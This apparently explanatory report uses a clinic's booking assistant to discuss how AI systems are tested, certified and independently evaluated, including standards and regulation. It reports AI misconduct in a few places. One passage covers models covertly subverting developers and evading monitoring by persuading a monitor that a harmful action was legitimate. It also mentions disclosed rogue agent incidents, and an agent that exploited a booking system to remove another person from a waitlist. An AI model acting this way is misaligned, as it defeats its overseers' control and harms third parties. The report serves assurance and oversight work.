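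Ammann's plan contains an answer, though she doesn't address it to them. The untrusted AI has to supply a proof with its work, and the trusted program that checks the proof needn't be as capable as the AI. This works for a firewall because engineers can write down its requirement, but the clinic's advice has no formal requirement that the AI could prove it meets.

Another criticism is that proofs move the need for trust rather than removing it. Amer and colleagues stress that a perfectly enforced policy can still be wrong. Ammann largely agrees, and expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. The programme therefore funds tools that help people write and question specifications, and monitors that check whether observations still fit the world model. At the clinic, such a monitor might detect that fewer callers than expected were following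 the instruction. Ammann also leaves open how much the approach depends on the reliability of the AI systems that help to build it.

### Whether statistical certificates are the best available

Chaudhary and colleagues, who developed Lumos, take nearly the opposite view, arguing that black-box statistical certification provides "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". They cite the familiar obstacles to proofs about a network's interior (scale, loose bounds and secret parameters) and add that new designs appear faster than researchers can write verifiers for them. They also consider some local failures inevitable in such a large input space, so they think the sensible question is how common failures are.

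These reasons are convincing for R2 on a rented model, but the claim is too broad. The clinic's access rules guarantee R1 for every prompt, which no sample could do. A clinic that can run an open model can also use BEAVER to get more than black-box tests provide, as Chaudhary and colleagues did.

Dalrymple and colleagues object to statistical evidence mainly because it assumes that use will resemble the test. Proofs would avoid this assumption only if the world model covered everything that might differ in use, and that is also an assumption. The two sides disagree more about which assumption is easier to justify than about logic. A clinic can compare its test messages with last month's real ones, but it has no similar way to check a model of everything callers might do.

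The two approaches also overlap. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a sound upper bound on the probability of failure as a guarantee. In a Lumos test of R2, the prompt distribution serves as a small world model, the judge applies the specification, and the statistical calculation serves as the verifier. To meet the full definition of guaranteed safe AI, the clinic would have to extend that world model to cover whether the son believes the assistant's reply, whether he calls an ambulance and how soon it arrives.

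## Recording the findings and arguing from them

All evidence about the clinic's assistant rests on assumptions, and the people who rely on that evidence were usually not there when those assumptions were made. The clinic therefore needs a written record of each test, and an argument from those records to a decision about using the assistant.

### What a test record contains

To repeat a test, another person needs to know everything that could have changed the answers: the model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the tools. To interpret the result, they also need the number of runs, the oracle, the counts with their interval, any runs the testers left out, and the severity of the failures. Here is an invented record for R2.

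| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Requirement | R2, version 3: if a message describes an emergency, the first sentence of the reply tells the person to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department now |
| System | Assistant release 4.2, with the supplier's dated model version and filter version 9 |
| Full prompt | System prompt 17, the opening-hours page of 1 December and the complete prompt of every run, all attached |
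| Sampling | Temperature 0.5, at most 300 tokens per reply |
| Tools | The real look-up and booking code, connected to a calendar with 400 invented patients |
| Messages | 600 emergencies that a nurse found among November's messages, without identifying details |
| Runs | One per message, on 2 December 2026 |
| Oracle | A nurse read every reply; a second nurse reread 100 and disagreed about one |
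| Exclusions | 6 runs in which the calendar timed out and the assistant sent no reply |
| Result | 3 failures in 594 runs, or 0.5% (95% interval: 0.1% to 1.5%) |
| Severity | 1 life-threatening (a heart attack booked for Tuesday), 2 serious (same-day appointments) |

A caller who gets no reply gets no instruction to seek emergency care, so a strict reader would count the six excluded time-outs as failures. This raises the failure rate to 9 in 600, or 1.5%, with an interval from 0.7% to 2.8%. The reader can make this correction without repeating the test because the record lists the time-outs.

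Even a complete record may not allow an exact repeat. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A clinic that rents its model doesn't have the weights, so once the supplier retires the version in the record, nobody outside the supplier can repeat the test exactly.

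The attached prompts contain patients' own words, which can identify someone even without a name. The clinic would have to publish a summary and show the full record only to reviewers bound by confidentiality.

### Reporting formats and what published reports omit

Researchers proposed several standard formats in 2025 and 2026, each covering a different part of such a record. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for developers' reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Among other things, it addresses claims that a model scores "above human average" without making clear which humans. The clinic's specimen has a similar gap because it doesn't compare the assistant with a receptionist.

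Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards in 2025 to describe an evaluation's context, including who carried it out and what access they had. Based on a review of 68 papers, *EvalCards* (2025) groups the failings of current reports into problems of reproducibility, accessibility and accountability, and proposes a general format for reporting results.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) try to join these parts. Evaluators have seldom adopted forms they must fill in by hand, so software assembles each card from existing descriptions of the benchmark, the model and the individual runs. The card also traces each score to the exact material behind it, such as a GPT-5 score of 0.994 "on MATH" that comes from the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark. By the researchers' own comparison, no earlier format covers all of this, though a clinic with one assistant and a few tests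 may not need it.

They then applied the format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models.

| What the audit measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat them | 96.5% |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

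Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the developers filled in none of the basic settings and the outside parties filled in 16.6%. Developers may have published some of the missing information where the software didn't look. But the last two rows of the table are a good reason to distrust a lone score. Usually only one organisation has reported a result for a given model and benchmark. When several have, they disagree about half the time, and the missing settings make it hard to find out why.

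### System cards as evidence

Much of the public evidence about a rented model is in its system card. A system card extends the older model card, which summarises a model's uses, limits and test results, to cover the system around the model. The clinic can learn things from the card that it can't measure, such as how the developer trained the model. The card is weaker evidence for R2, because the developer chooses which tests to report and runs them without the clinic's system prompt, filters or tools.

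System cards also leave many of their requirements unstated. For instance, a card may report how often a model refuses a certain kind of question without stating that the model should refuse such questions. Khuu and colleagues used justification diagrams, which link a claim to the reasons and evidence for it, to trace claims in the GPT-5 System Card back to requirements. According to Moshood and colleagues' summary, the study identified 74 claims and 22 implicit requirements behind them. The diagrams exposed gaps in both the coverage of requirements and the supporting evidence.

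That averages more than three claims per requirement, but the ratio is a poor measure of support because several claims may rest on one test and some requirements may have hardly any claims. The analysis was also done on paper, so it can identify claims that lack evidence but not false claims with plausible evidence. Finding those requires testing of the kind that LEST does.

### Building an assurance case

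An assurance case makes these links explicit from the start. Its author states a claim about the system, divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good case also records reasons why the evidence could be wrong or irrelevant.

OpenAI writes such cases about safety, called safety cases, for the training of its models. In November 2026 it also gave the evaluator Apollo Research four claims to assess about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

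1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claims depend on one another. A lack of observed attempts is good evidence for the third claim only if someone would have noticed an attempt, and the fourth claim is partly that someone would. The clinic has the same problem if it cites the absence of complaints about missed emergencies, because the patients with most reason to complain may have died.

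The clinic's own case might start from the claim that release 4.2 is at least as safe as the receptionists it would replace.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Why it supports the claim | Recorded doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: no reply contains another patient's record | A machine-checked proof about the records service | The service returns only records that the caller may see, so no others can reach the prompt | Confusion of two patients with one name; misfiled letters; records memorised in training |
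| R2, written messages: the assistant misses at most 2.8% of emergencies | The test record above, counting time-outs as failures | Next month's messages should resemble November's | The nurse may have overlooked vague emergencies when choosing messages |
| R2, calls in which the assistant has to ask for symptoms: it misses at most 5.7% | 5 failures in 200 simulated calls (invented) | The simulated callers hold back facts, as real callers often do | Simulated callers tend to be too cooperative |
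| Receptionists disclose no fewer records and miss no fewer emergencies | None | | Nobody has measured the receptionists |

The last row makes the exercise worthwhile because it shows that the clinic can't yet support its main claim, even with a proof and two respectable tests. More testing of the assistant won't help. The clinic has to measure its receptionists or make a different claim, such as that the assistant is safe while a nurse listens to every call. The doubt about vague emergencies is also serious, because a message that the nurse didn't recognise as an emergency is the kind that the assistant might miss.

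### How confidence combines

A claim that needs several premises accumulates their doubts. The proof for R1 supports the clinic's claim only if the proved code is the code in use, the formal rule means what the clinic intends, the login identifies the right person, staff file records correctly and the model has memorised none of them. If *d*ᵢ is the probability that premise *i* is false, then

*P*(all premises hold) ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ).

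If the clinic has a 2% doubt about each of the five premises, it can be at least 90% confident in R1, whether or not the premises are related. Even if the proof itself is beyond reasonable doubt, the confidence it gives in R1 can never exceed the confidence in the weakest premise.

Separate pieces of evidence for the same claim can reduce doubt. If one has a 5% chance of being misleading and another has a 10% chance, the chance that both are misleading is 0.5% when their errors are independent, but it can be as high as 5% when they aren't. Replayed messages and simulated calls that rely on the same nurse's idea of an emergency are not independent, so the clinic shouldn't multiply the two probabilities.

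Doubt about a test also limits the failure rate that the clinic can claim. Suppose that it is 95% sure that the assistant misses at most 2.8% of written emergencies. In the worst case, the assistant fails every time if that belief is wrong, so the chance that it mishandles the next emergency could be as high as

0.95 × 2.8% + 0.05 × 100% = 7.7%.

Halving the 2.8% would lower this figure to 6.3%, while halving the 5% doubt would lower it to 5.2%. The worst case is extreme, since someone would have noticed an assistant that always failed. Even so, the clinic may gain more from a second opinion on its choice of messages than from several hundred extra runs.

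### The criticism of confirmation bias

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, a criticism the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made of safety cases. The best-known example is the safety case for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

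A reasonable defence is that test reports without an argument suffer from the same bias, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to criticise. This defence depends on having critics who are willing to do so, because authors left to themselves may record only the doubts they can answer. The clinic could ask someone else to argue that the assistant is unsafe, and it should set its limits for R2 before it sees any results.

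METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, showed what an outside critic can add when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which argued that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), METR agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, not to safeguards or training. It also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. The reason for the low risk matters for the next model, because safeguards might still work on a more capable model, but the lack of an ability offers no protection once a model gains it.

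### Who has access and who may redact

METR could make that criticism because it had seen the confidential version of Anthropic's report. Developers keep some evidence secret for commercial or security reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) proposes letting outsiders examine such evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own risk team's.

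OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and involved four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's terms for two of them differ noticeably from Anthropic's terms for METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Most internal tools and systems; not customer data, legally privileged information or, usually, model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety case documents |
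| Length | Not stated | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the developer may remove | Information in predefined categories, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may still disclose | Its actual access and its opinion of the redactions | How redactions and refused statements limit its conclusions | Refused requests, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

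OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing anything based on a conversation with an employee, unless it can establish the fact independently.

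An evaluator's right to disclose the limits on its work is valuable because readers otherwise can't tell a weak finding from a censored one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Because METR could disclose the removal, readers know that the evidence exists, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it, even though METR considered much of it ambiguous.

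Redaction can also make a system look safer than it is. In its review of the August report, METR concluded from confidential examples that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and Anthropic's monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

Money is another possible source of bias. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic argues that pooled or government money would be better. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz considers its role close to contract work. Goodfire's work may still improve the models, but it isn't an independent check.

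The clinic is too small to host resident evaluators, but it could have a nurse from another practice grade the replies and a security firm examine R1. The clinic could agree in writing that both may give their full findings to its insurer or regulator.

### When evidence expires

A test record describes the system on the day of the test. After a change, how much of the record still applies depends on the assumptions behind the evidence.

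| Change | Proof for R1 | Tests of R2 |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Still valid, but the new model may have memorised different data | Expired |
| The clinic edits the system prompt or the opening-hours page | Still valid | Expired, though a rerun of the saved messages is cheap |
| The assistant gains a tool for sending letters | Incomplete until someone proves that the tool can't expose a record | Expired |
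| Patients start to describe a new illness | Still valid | Valid only for the older kinds of message |

After editing the system prompt, the clinic can compare the old and new verdicts message by message. If nine verdicts change and seven of them get worse, the edit may be harmful, but at least seven of nine would get worse about 9% of the time even if each change were equally likely to be better or worse. The nurse should read those seven replies before anyone draws a conclusion.

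External reviews also go out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November but assessed the models as they stood on 15 July. METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe and found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review could not have settled the same questions for the models in use by November.

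One remedy is to give each assessment a date range and repeat it on a schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not those companies released a model in that time. The clinic could run a full test of R2 every three months and another after every change.

### Returning incidents to the tests

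An incident in real use can reveal a kind of failure that no tester thought of. When the assistant offered an appointment to the man whose father was grey and sweating, the clinic should have saved the full prompt and the versions of everything involved, as in a test record. The clinic can repair the cause as it would for a red team's finding, then add the message to the test set, along with variations in which the patient is the sender's wife or the skin is "clammy" instead of sweaty.

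These would distort the measured failure rate, as a red team's successful messages would, so they belong in a separate set from the random sample. Developers will also adjust the system until it passes them, and after that a pass shows only that the old fault hasn't returned.

The clinic can also learn from other organisations' incidents. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). For each case, the clinic can check whether its assistant has the tool or permission that made the failure possible, and write a test if it does. The count doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because it comes without the number of sessions and includes only incidents that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish.

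Some incidents should change the assurance case and not just the tests. Anthropic's August report used a benchmark of how well models conceal their actions as a proxy for how well they could evade Anthropic's monitoring. According to 春夏冬, METR objected that the benchmark missed tactics that models later used in real incidents, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. At least one incident was also of a kind the report had argued was unlikely. Adding that incident to a test set would repair the benchmark without addressing the argument, so METR treated the incident as a reason to doubt the argument as a whole.

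## Standards and official guidance

A standard is a published document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets out common terms, a process or the contents of a record. Organisations follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. An insurer who wants to compare the clinic's assistant with another clinic's needs both clinics to use the same terms and keep the same kind of records, which a standard makes possible.

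Testing standards usually don't specify how low the failure rate must be or how much evidence is enough. Suppose two suppliers tested R2, the requirement about emergencies, under the same standard. One sent 50 messages and required at least 95% of the replies to be correct, while the other sent 5,000 and required at least 99.9%. Both may have followed the standard, so the clinic still has to ask each supplier how many messages it sent and what percentage of correct replies it required.

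### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

ISO and IEC are writing a series of documents on testing AI, numbered 42119. Four parts bear on the clinic's assistant.

| Part | Subject | Latest listed status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second final draft, at the approval stage since February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | In preparation (August 2026) |
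| 8 | Prompt-based text-to-text systems | In preparation, with a working draft (June 2026) |

All four are technical specifications, a form that ISO uses for subjects still under technical development.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies the older software testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 to AI. Testers identify the system's risks, then choose tests that address them. The clinic would judge how likely and how serious a failure of each requirement is, and focus its testing on the greatest risks. Part 2 also describes specialist tests of data quality and of models. These mainly suit an organisation that trains its own model, but a clinic that rents one can still test its own data, for example by checking that the opening-hours page is up to date.

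ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* has progressed more slowly. National bodies voted on a final draft between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. It reached the approval stage again on 6 February 2026, but in August the US standards body ANSI was still selling the second draft rather than a published specification.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is intended to give guidance on red teaming for every type of AI, from identifying attack vectors to reporting findings. The project began in April 2025, and in August 2026 the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage.

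ISO/IEC's planned *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is the closest to the clinic's needs. The proposal for it points out that Parts 2 and 3 give high-level guidance for any type of AI and nothing specific to systems that answer prompts. Part 8 is meant to fill this gap with requirements and guidance on assessing quality, including safety. It is also meant to explain how red teaming and benchmarking complement each other, and how to interpret and document the results.

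Singapore put the document forward at a meeting it hosted in April 2026, which more than 35 national bodies attended, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). By June a working group had prepared a draft of Part 8, but ISO/IEC still listed the project at its first registered stage. International standards typically take several years of review and voting.

The proposed scope of Part 8 leaves out some of the clinic's risks. It limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, which excludes poisoned training data and penetration tests of the clinic's network. It also covers text-to-text systems, which take in and produce text, so it may not cover faults such as the phone software transcribing a patient number wrongly or the assistant writing the wrong entry in the calendar.

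### How much of Part 3 applies to prompts

The main text of the 2025 draft of Part 3 has about seven pages on formal methods, three on simulation and one on evaluation. Its account of formal methods relies heavily on neural network classifiers.

The draft expresses a requirement as a condition on the input *x*, a function *y* = *f*(*x*) and a condition on the output *y*. The clinic can try to write its own requirements in this form.

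| Requirement | Condition on *x* | Function *f* | Condition on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft's example | A slightly lighter or darker version of a given picture of a dog | The image classifier | The label is "dog" |
| R1 | Any query, together with the caller's login | The clinic's query code | Every record is one that this caller may see |
| R2 | Any prompt in which someone describes an emergency | The language model | The reply directs the person to emergency care |

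R1 fits well because a program can check both its conditions and the query code always gives the same result for the same login and data. R2 doesn't fit because neither of its conditions has a formal definition and the model can give many outputs for one input. The draft's formal methods therefore apply much more easily to the code around the model than to the model's answers.

The draft also recommends strengthening the conditions when a solver can neither prove nor refute a property. A stronger condition on the input covers fewer inputs, so a clinic that followed this advice might end up with a valid proof about only ten exact phrasings of "chest pain". Anyone relying on the proof would need to know that the original claim was broader.

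The draft's terminology also needs work. It gives the usual definition of soundness but also describes it as correctly identifying all valid behaviours, which conflicts with that definition. A tool that approves everything would be sound by this description because it identifies every valid behaviour, even though it also approves invalid ones and so is unsound in the usual sense. A supplier who relied on the description could call a useless tool sound, and establishing common terms is one of the main purposes of a standard.

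The pages on simulation focus on cyber-physical systems, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, in which software controls machinery. Most of the reasons for simulation given there also apply to the clinic. Simulated calls don't endanger patients, and testers can repeat rare cases and treat a rented model as a black box.

Making the simulation realistic is difficult, because a frightened son's next sentence is harder to predict than a car's braking distance. According to the draft, an adaptable simulation should also reduce unwanted bias in the results. This is doubtful for the clinic, because simulated callers tend to be more cooperative than real ones and represent some dialects poorly.

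The short section on evaluation probably applies best to language model systems. Its examples include user acceptance tests and monitoring for drift (gradual change in the data or the system's performance). It refers readers to ISO/IEC TS 25058 for most of the detail.

### Related technical standards

ISO/IEC TS 25058 gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against SQuARE, a family of standards that divides quality into characteristics such as reliability. This guidance helps evaluators decide what to measure. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Applying these methods to a language model raises the same problems of scale and meaning as the proofs do.

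ISO/IEC 24029-3, a companion on statistical methods, is still a draft. BSI, the British standards body, released it in February 2026 as *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Statistical methods are the more practical of the two for a clinic that rents its model.

IEEE 1012, from the engineering association IEEE, covers the verification and validation of systems, software and hardware in general. It assigns a system an integrity level from 1 to 4, based on how serious and how likely its failures are, and sets minimum tasks for each level. This comes closer than the ISO/IEC drafts to defining how much work is enough. However, the tasks are activities such as hazard analysis, and completing all of them would not measure how often the clinic's assistant misses an emergency.

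### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. The Measure function of its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework covers choosing metrics and using them to evaluate a system. In January 2026, NIST also issued draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models, which cover choosing a benchmark, running the test and reporting the results.

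A more recent draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), addresses uplift, the difference that AI assistance makes to what people can do. NIST's centre for AI standards, CAISSI, released it for public comment on 24 November. Uplift studies usually concern dangerous abilities, such as making a weapon, but the clinic similarly needs to know whether callers with the assistant reach emergency care more often than callers without it. A benchmark of the model alone can't measure this.

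### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes some of this testing a legal duty for high-risk systems, including those used for emergency healthcare patient triage. R2 requires the clinic's booking assistant to sort emergencies from other calls, so a lawyer would have to consider whether it falls into this category.

The provider of a high-risk system must test it before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. The provider must also keep technical documentation that includes dated and signed test reports, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set the threshold, so a provider could in principle choose 95% or 99.9% for R2, but would have to choose before the test and be able to defend the choice.

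These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the supporting standards were late. Under the proposal, they would apply by December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as emergency triage, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. A clinic in the EU needs to confirm which date the law now sets for its system.

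Under the Act, authorities presume that a system meets a legal requirement if it follows a European standard that covers the requirement and that the Commission has recognised for this purpose. One candidate for recognition is a draft on cybersecurity for AI systems, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent to their members for comment in May 2026. It could eventually help a supplier argue that its protection against prompt injection is adequate, but it would be of little use for R2.

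Suppliers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Suppliers must document their models and give certain information to companies that build on them. Suppliers of free and open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model is one of the most capable, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Suppliers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial tests.

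A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Under the code, providers of models with systemic risk should run rigorous, reproducible evaluations and, in most cases, use independent outside evaluators. This should give the clinic better information about the model it rents, but it doesn't replace testing the whole assistant with the clinic's own instructions, filters and tools.

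### Singapore's starter kits

Singapore's starter kit for LLM applications, which IMDA released in January 2026, is the most practical of these documents. It is voluntary and addresses five risks: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts. It draws on tests by more than 30 companies.

Unlike the ISO/IEC proposal for Part 8, which deliberately avoids giving numbers, the kit suggests as good practice at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. The table shows how little a perfect score on such a test would prove about R2. It assumes that the test messages are drawn independently from those the assistant receives, and that there are 20 emergencies a day.

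| Prompts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Missed emergencies, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.9 a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.2 a day |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6 a day |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.3 a day |

The suggested sizes are therefore suitable for finding common faults, but not for showing that serious failures are rare. IMDA advises more effort for higher risks, but its one calculation for rare failures appears to be wrong. According to a footnote, detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. At that failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is only 63% for 10,000 prompts. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

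IMDA rejects a universal pass mark and tells each organisation to set its own threshold before testing. For severe or irreversible harm, it recommends a "hard gate" of zero failures on the benchmark. Where no absolute limit is obvious, an organisation can compare the application with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or the application's previous version. The clinic could use a hard gate for a fixed set of classic emergencies and compare the application with its receptionists on all other cases.

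The kit illustrates the choice with Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. Litmus has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses, so an application could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. IMDA explains that most users of a government chatbot are not determined attackers, and that even a single failure on a high-stakes topic requires investigation, whatever the overall score. Without that requirement, the default would be far too lenient for R2, because a system that handled 95% of emergencies correctly would miss about one a day if it received 20 a day.

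Ready-made tests are less useful for R1. IMDA recommends no standard benchmark for data leakage because sensitive data differ between applications. The clinic therefore has to write its own tests based on its records.

A second toolkit, for testing AI agents, followed in October 2026. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that testers check which tools an agent used, what information it read, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. They also examine the whole sequence of actions, not only the final result, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

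One incident cited at the launch involved an agent in Australia whose task was to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. The agent could have passed a test that checked only whether the user got a place. The clinic's assistant could fail in the same way by cancelling one patient's appointment to make room for another's, without breaking R1 or R2.

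### Accreditation and certification

A clinic without its own testers has to hire some, and may find it hard to judge whether they are competent. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms on 18 May 2026. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes it as reportedly the first in Asia. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, runs the scheme. In October it accredited the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

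In AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors compare a firm's testing services with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit and examine the firm's track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers specific competencies, so a firm accredited to test for data leaks may have no recognised skill in judging medical advice. The programme cautions that accreditation does not guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe. A firm's assessment also does not cover later changes to the system, and the buyer remains responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

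The clinic can therefore learn from the scheme that a firm knows how to carry out recognised tests, but not whether those tests predict failures in real use. The foundation could investigate this by giving every accredited firm the same system with known faults and publishing how many each firm found.

For R1, the clinic might prefer a firm that specialises in security. CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, has opened an accreditation for companies that test the security of systems using language models, because conventional penetration testers may never have dealt with prompt injection, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

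Both schemes assess the tester. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's system for managing AI, but a well-managed organisation can still have a poor product. Certifying the application itself would require a claim about its behaviour. Lumos, the research tool in which users write a prompt distribution as a program, comes closest to supporting such a claim. A certificate for R2 based on Lumos might state that, with 95% confidence, release 4.2 misses at most 1% of the emergencies that a named program generates. Another tester could run the same program to check the result.

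A public scheme based on this calculation would also need someone to confirm that the program fairly represents real callers, approve the judge that marks the replies, and withdraw the certificate when the supplier changes the model. The scheme would have to keep its test messages secret or generate new ones each time, since developers could otherwise adjust their systems to pass.

### Whether to standardise now

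The proposal for Part 8 argues for acting soon because organisations now assess the quality and safety of prompt-based systems in fragmented and inconsistent ways. Industry, including model developers, is asking for common methods, which would make results easier to reproduce and compare. The audit by Reuel and colleagues supports this account of current practice, since nearly all the published results they examined left out at least one basic setting. Delay also creates a legal problem in Europe, where suppliers face duties before the standards that would help them comply are ready.

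The opposing case is that the practice is too young to standardise. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, warns that standards for certifying assurance processes may be too static for such a changeable field. It also reports that cost has been a barrier to certification for many firms. Singapore's kit for LLM applications needed a companion for agents within nine months, so a standard that takes several years to develop could describe a kind of product that few people still use.

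Standards set too early can also give weak methods undeserved authority. In the nine-body joint testing exercise, judge models often disagreed with human annotators. If a standard had already required one of those models, testers might have kept using it because an auditor expected it.

Some governments are developing best-practice guidance as an intermediate step towards formal standards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, completed its first such guidance in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For the development of the most advanced models, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes first working out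 good practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards. AISI says there that it does not want to impose requirements. Such guidance is quicker to revise than a formal standard, but suppliers can also ignore it more easily.

The two cases conflict less when applied to specific parts of a standard. Definitions and the contents of a test record change slowly, so there is little reason to delay standardising them. Attack methods and judge models change within months, so they belong in guidance that is updated often. Thresholds depend on the use, since the acceptable rate of missed heart attacks is lower than that of clumsy summaries.

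Part 8's proposal partly follows this division by setting qualitative objectives and no minimum number of prompts. This should keep it useful for longer, but it works against the aim of comparable results, because a test with 50 prompts and one with 50,000 could both conform. Requiring every report to state the number of prompts, the failures and the confidence interval would solve much of this problem without fixing a minimum. The clinic can already include that requirement in its contract with a supplier, along with its own threshold for R2 and a duty to repeat the test whenever the model changes.
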